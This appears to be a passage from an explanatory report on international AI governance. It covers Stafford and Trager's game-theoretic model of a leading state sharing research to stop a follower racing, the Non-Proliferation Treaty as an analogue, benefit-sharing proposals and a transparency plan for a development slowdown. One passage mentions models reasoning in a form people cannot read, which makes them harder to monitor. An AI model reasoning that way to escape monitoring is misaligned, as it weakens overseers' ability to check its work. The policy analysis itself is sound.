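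If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap. The follower would now accept it even at a gap of 1, but the leader has less to fear from a race, so stopping is worth 27.9 to it at that gap, compared with 26.8 for sharing. A larger penalty for losing can therefore make a deal easier to reach.

The outcome depends on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind either gives up or accepts a deal. If they are worth more, the follower keeps racing however far behind it is, and the leader will offer a deal to stop it only if the gap is small enough. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it also requires that discoveries come often, that any one of them is unlikely to be transformative AI, and that the stakes are high. If ordinary advances are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever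 the gap.

A leak can therefore help or hurt. In the example, narrowing the gap from 3 to 2 makes a deal possible, but narrowing it from 2 to 1 makes a deal impossible.

### Why cash can fail where sharing works

No court can enforce the deal. The leader keeps sharing because the follower could otherwise start racing again from only two units behind, and each shared unit preserves that threat.

If the leader paid cash instead, the gap would grow with every discovery. Suppose the follower would give up racing at a gap of 5. At that point, the leader can stop paying without causing the follower to race. At a gap of 4, the follower knows that one more discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at 4, which gives the follower a reason to race at 3, and so on back to the start. A single large payment doesn't help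 either, because the follower can take the money and continue its research.

This unravelling happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If discoveries are rare, the follower can expect many more payments even at a gap of 4, and a cash deal may last. Stafford and Trager find some cases where only a cash deal works. Cash also has an advantage if something unexpected breaks the deal, because the follower will be further behind by then and less likely to race.

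Letting the follower use the leader's models over the internet would probably have the same weakness as cash. The follower would benefit from the technology without learning how to build it, so its threat to race would fade.

### When one side can't check the other

Stafford and Trager also test what happens if the follower can do research in secret. It can't openly use its secret discoveries, but it might reach transformative AI first, and it still receives the leader's older results if its own research goes badly. The leader finds out only if the secret research causes a failure. In some cases the follower would cheat, so the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. In others the follower stays honest because research is expensive, failures hurt it too, and transformative AI is too far away to justify the risk.

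A secret AI project, however, might not cause any failure that outsiders notice. Even if a follower could hide such a project, it might prefer free results to paying for its own research. Stafford and Trager also suggest that the chance to cheat a little could persuade some followers to join, and that large-scale cheating would require visible hiring and spending.

In a separate version, the follower can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule, whatever it has discovered. Suppose it has to share one unit every three periods. At the example's rate, it makes 1.2 discoveries in that time on average but has a 22% chance of making none. If its bad luck lasts long enough, the gap closes and it has nothing left to share. The follower can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses even though the leader was honest.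 Such a deal can still be worthwhile if the chance and value of each discovery are moderate and transformative AI is unlikely to come soon.

Each version removes monitoring for one side only. Neither shows that a deal would survive if both sides were unable to check each other.

### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include safety spending. Stafford and Trager expect the deal to relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety, because one side has stopped competing. This is plausible, but a leader that is certain to win won't necessarily become careful, and it could spend the money it saves on faster development.

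The model also assumes that both states can measure knowledge in units. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader could instead share everything it knew up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A cutoff date would be easier to agree on, but a close follower might already know most of what the leader offers. The leading Chinese developers, for example, might gain little from year-old results apart from details such as failed experiments.

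Each shared unit also moves the follower forward by one unit, so the follower never gets closer to the forbidden technology than the deal allows. Real research results vary widely in value, and basic results are hard to separate from dangerous ones. If an old training method were worth two units to the follower, the gap in the example would fall from 2 to 1 and the follower would start racing.

Finally, Stafford and Trager assume that shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it. This may be reasonable for a method that comes with instructions for safe use, but it is less convincing if the follower uses the method to train a model and then releases the weights without the leader's precautions.

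### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to being permanently second-class. The superpowers had reason to take these objections seriously, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the countries could build a weapon within a decade.

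The objectors wanted guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology, and the superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Article IV commits members to help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history because some countries were close enough to a weapon to make the superpowers offer concessions, and most were far enough from one to accept them.

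The political scientist Dane Swango disputed this reading in 2014. According to Stafford and Trager, he argued that the United States had not committed itself in 1968 to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Since those countries could get the technology without joining, it was hardly a reward for membership.

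Other accounts support some of Swango's doubts. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* says that several governments proposed clauses requiring the countries with nuclear technology to share information and materials. The negotiators rejected them and left Article IV ambiguous about what members had to share. An ISSF forum also says that new historical research challenges the simple, conventional story of the treaty as a set of bargains.

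Stafford and Trager reply that the offer still mattered to the countries giving up weapons, whatever the United States intended. In Swango's own account, non-aligned states and allies of the superpowers refused an unequal treaty unless they got something in return.

The trade became more explicit after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Most major suppliers then began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help. Case studies by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, summarised by the Belfer Center, show that the prospect of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join. The treaty therefore seems a better example of a trade after 1974 than in 1968.

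It is still hard to tell how much restraint resulted from sharing the technology. Some countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help made weapons more likely. Unlike the leaders in the model, the leaders under the treaty already had the forbidden technology.

### Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar bargains for AI. Leading states could offer AI benefits only to countries that follow safety rules, or promise them to countries that hold back from risky development. They could share resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money. The table compares these options by how much control the leader keeps and whether they would help a follower that went back to racing.

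| What the leader shares | Can the leader withdraw it? | Would it help the follower resume racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Research results | No, it can only withhold future ones | Yes |
| Use of a model through a service | Yes | A little, mainly through distillation |
| Rented computing power | Yes, but not the models the follower has already trained | Yes, while access lasts |
| Money | No, it can only stop future payments | Yes, if the follower can buy chips and hire researchers |

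A leader worried about cheating might prefer to share access or rented computing power, because it can cut off either one. But that ability makes the leader's own promise less credible to the follower. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could suddenly withdraw benefits a recipient had come to depend on, leaving the recipient more vulnerable than before. If Stafford and Trager are right, research results have the advantage of leaving the recipient able to respond to a broken promise.

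Dennis and colleagues also mention the risk that a smaller gap draws a follower into the race, as in the race models. Existing programmes are small and are mostly meant to help poorer countries or win allies. For example, the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI access and training in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues expect programmes for competing states to face greater political and security obstacles.

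### Making research public during a slowdown

A more radical proposal would give research results to everyone. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would jointly regulate AI development and check each other's data centres. A supplement to the plan, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends publishing almost all frontier algorithms, code and experiments immediately. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret.

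To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 18 days, even if a thief had the whole connection, but a few megabytes of code would get out in seconds. A public log would record everything that left.

The plan compares this proposal with two more secretive ones. In the first, researchers work inside a secure site but can go home, and outsiders see only edited reports. In the second, researchers can't leave or communicate with anyone outside. The plan includes very rough guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% if researchers can go home and 14% if they can't. If these guesses are about right, a government that let researchers go home would give up most public scrutiny, and almost half of the algorithmic progress would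 still leak.

The main argument for publishing is that independent experts could check whether development is safe. Publishing would also weaken the incentive to race, as in Gan's model of developers that share every finding. For example, a company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form people can't read. If it had to publish the method at once, its competitors would get the same advantage, and the models would be harder for everyone to monitor. Companies could still compete for chips, so Plan A also regulates computing power.

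Unlike in Stafford and Trager's trade, a country that cheats can still read the published research, so the leader can't punish it by withholding results without withholding them from everyone. Plan A relies on a different threat. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that if the agreement broke down, the two countries would be able to destroy computing power built after it was made. They could use remote kill switches or put new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

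Gan's pause model suggests that if openness brings the two countries closer together, it could make an agreement harder to keep. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up with a paused leader, less than the 6.9 months the agreement requires. If the countries start level, the agreement can last about a year when a secret project needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it can't start if a six-month lead is enough.

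In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a leader may share only if the follower is close behind. The models differ mainly because their leader keeps advancing, while both of Gan's countries stop and have to watch for a secret restart.

Openness could also make monitoring cheaper, since outside experts could search the public records for violations. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring reduces the required catch-up time to about 3.4 months, so the agreement with the equally equipped follower could begin after all. But experts would learn little about a hidden data centre from the public records of declared ones, and a hidden project would benefit from the published algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This argument is weaker during a pause, when the open projects aren't advancing.

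The biggest obstacle to the transparency plan is probably political. According to the plan, leading AI companies and much of the US government are likely to oppose it. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher supports the idea but says it would eliminate extremely valuable company secrets and require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

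The plan also includes the caveat that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them if they had to publish everything. A rule requiring certain tests could reduce this problem, but would be hard to write for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, propose restricting dangerous AI research instead of sharing it. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and verifies compliance. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications. Restricting research avoids giving cheaters newly published methods, but it leaves whoever is ahead in AI with fewer new results to offer in return for restraint.
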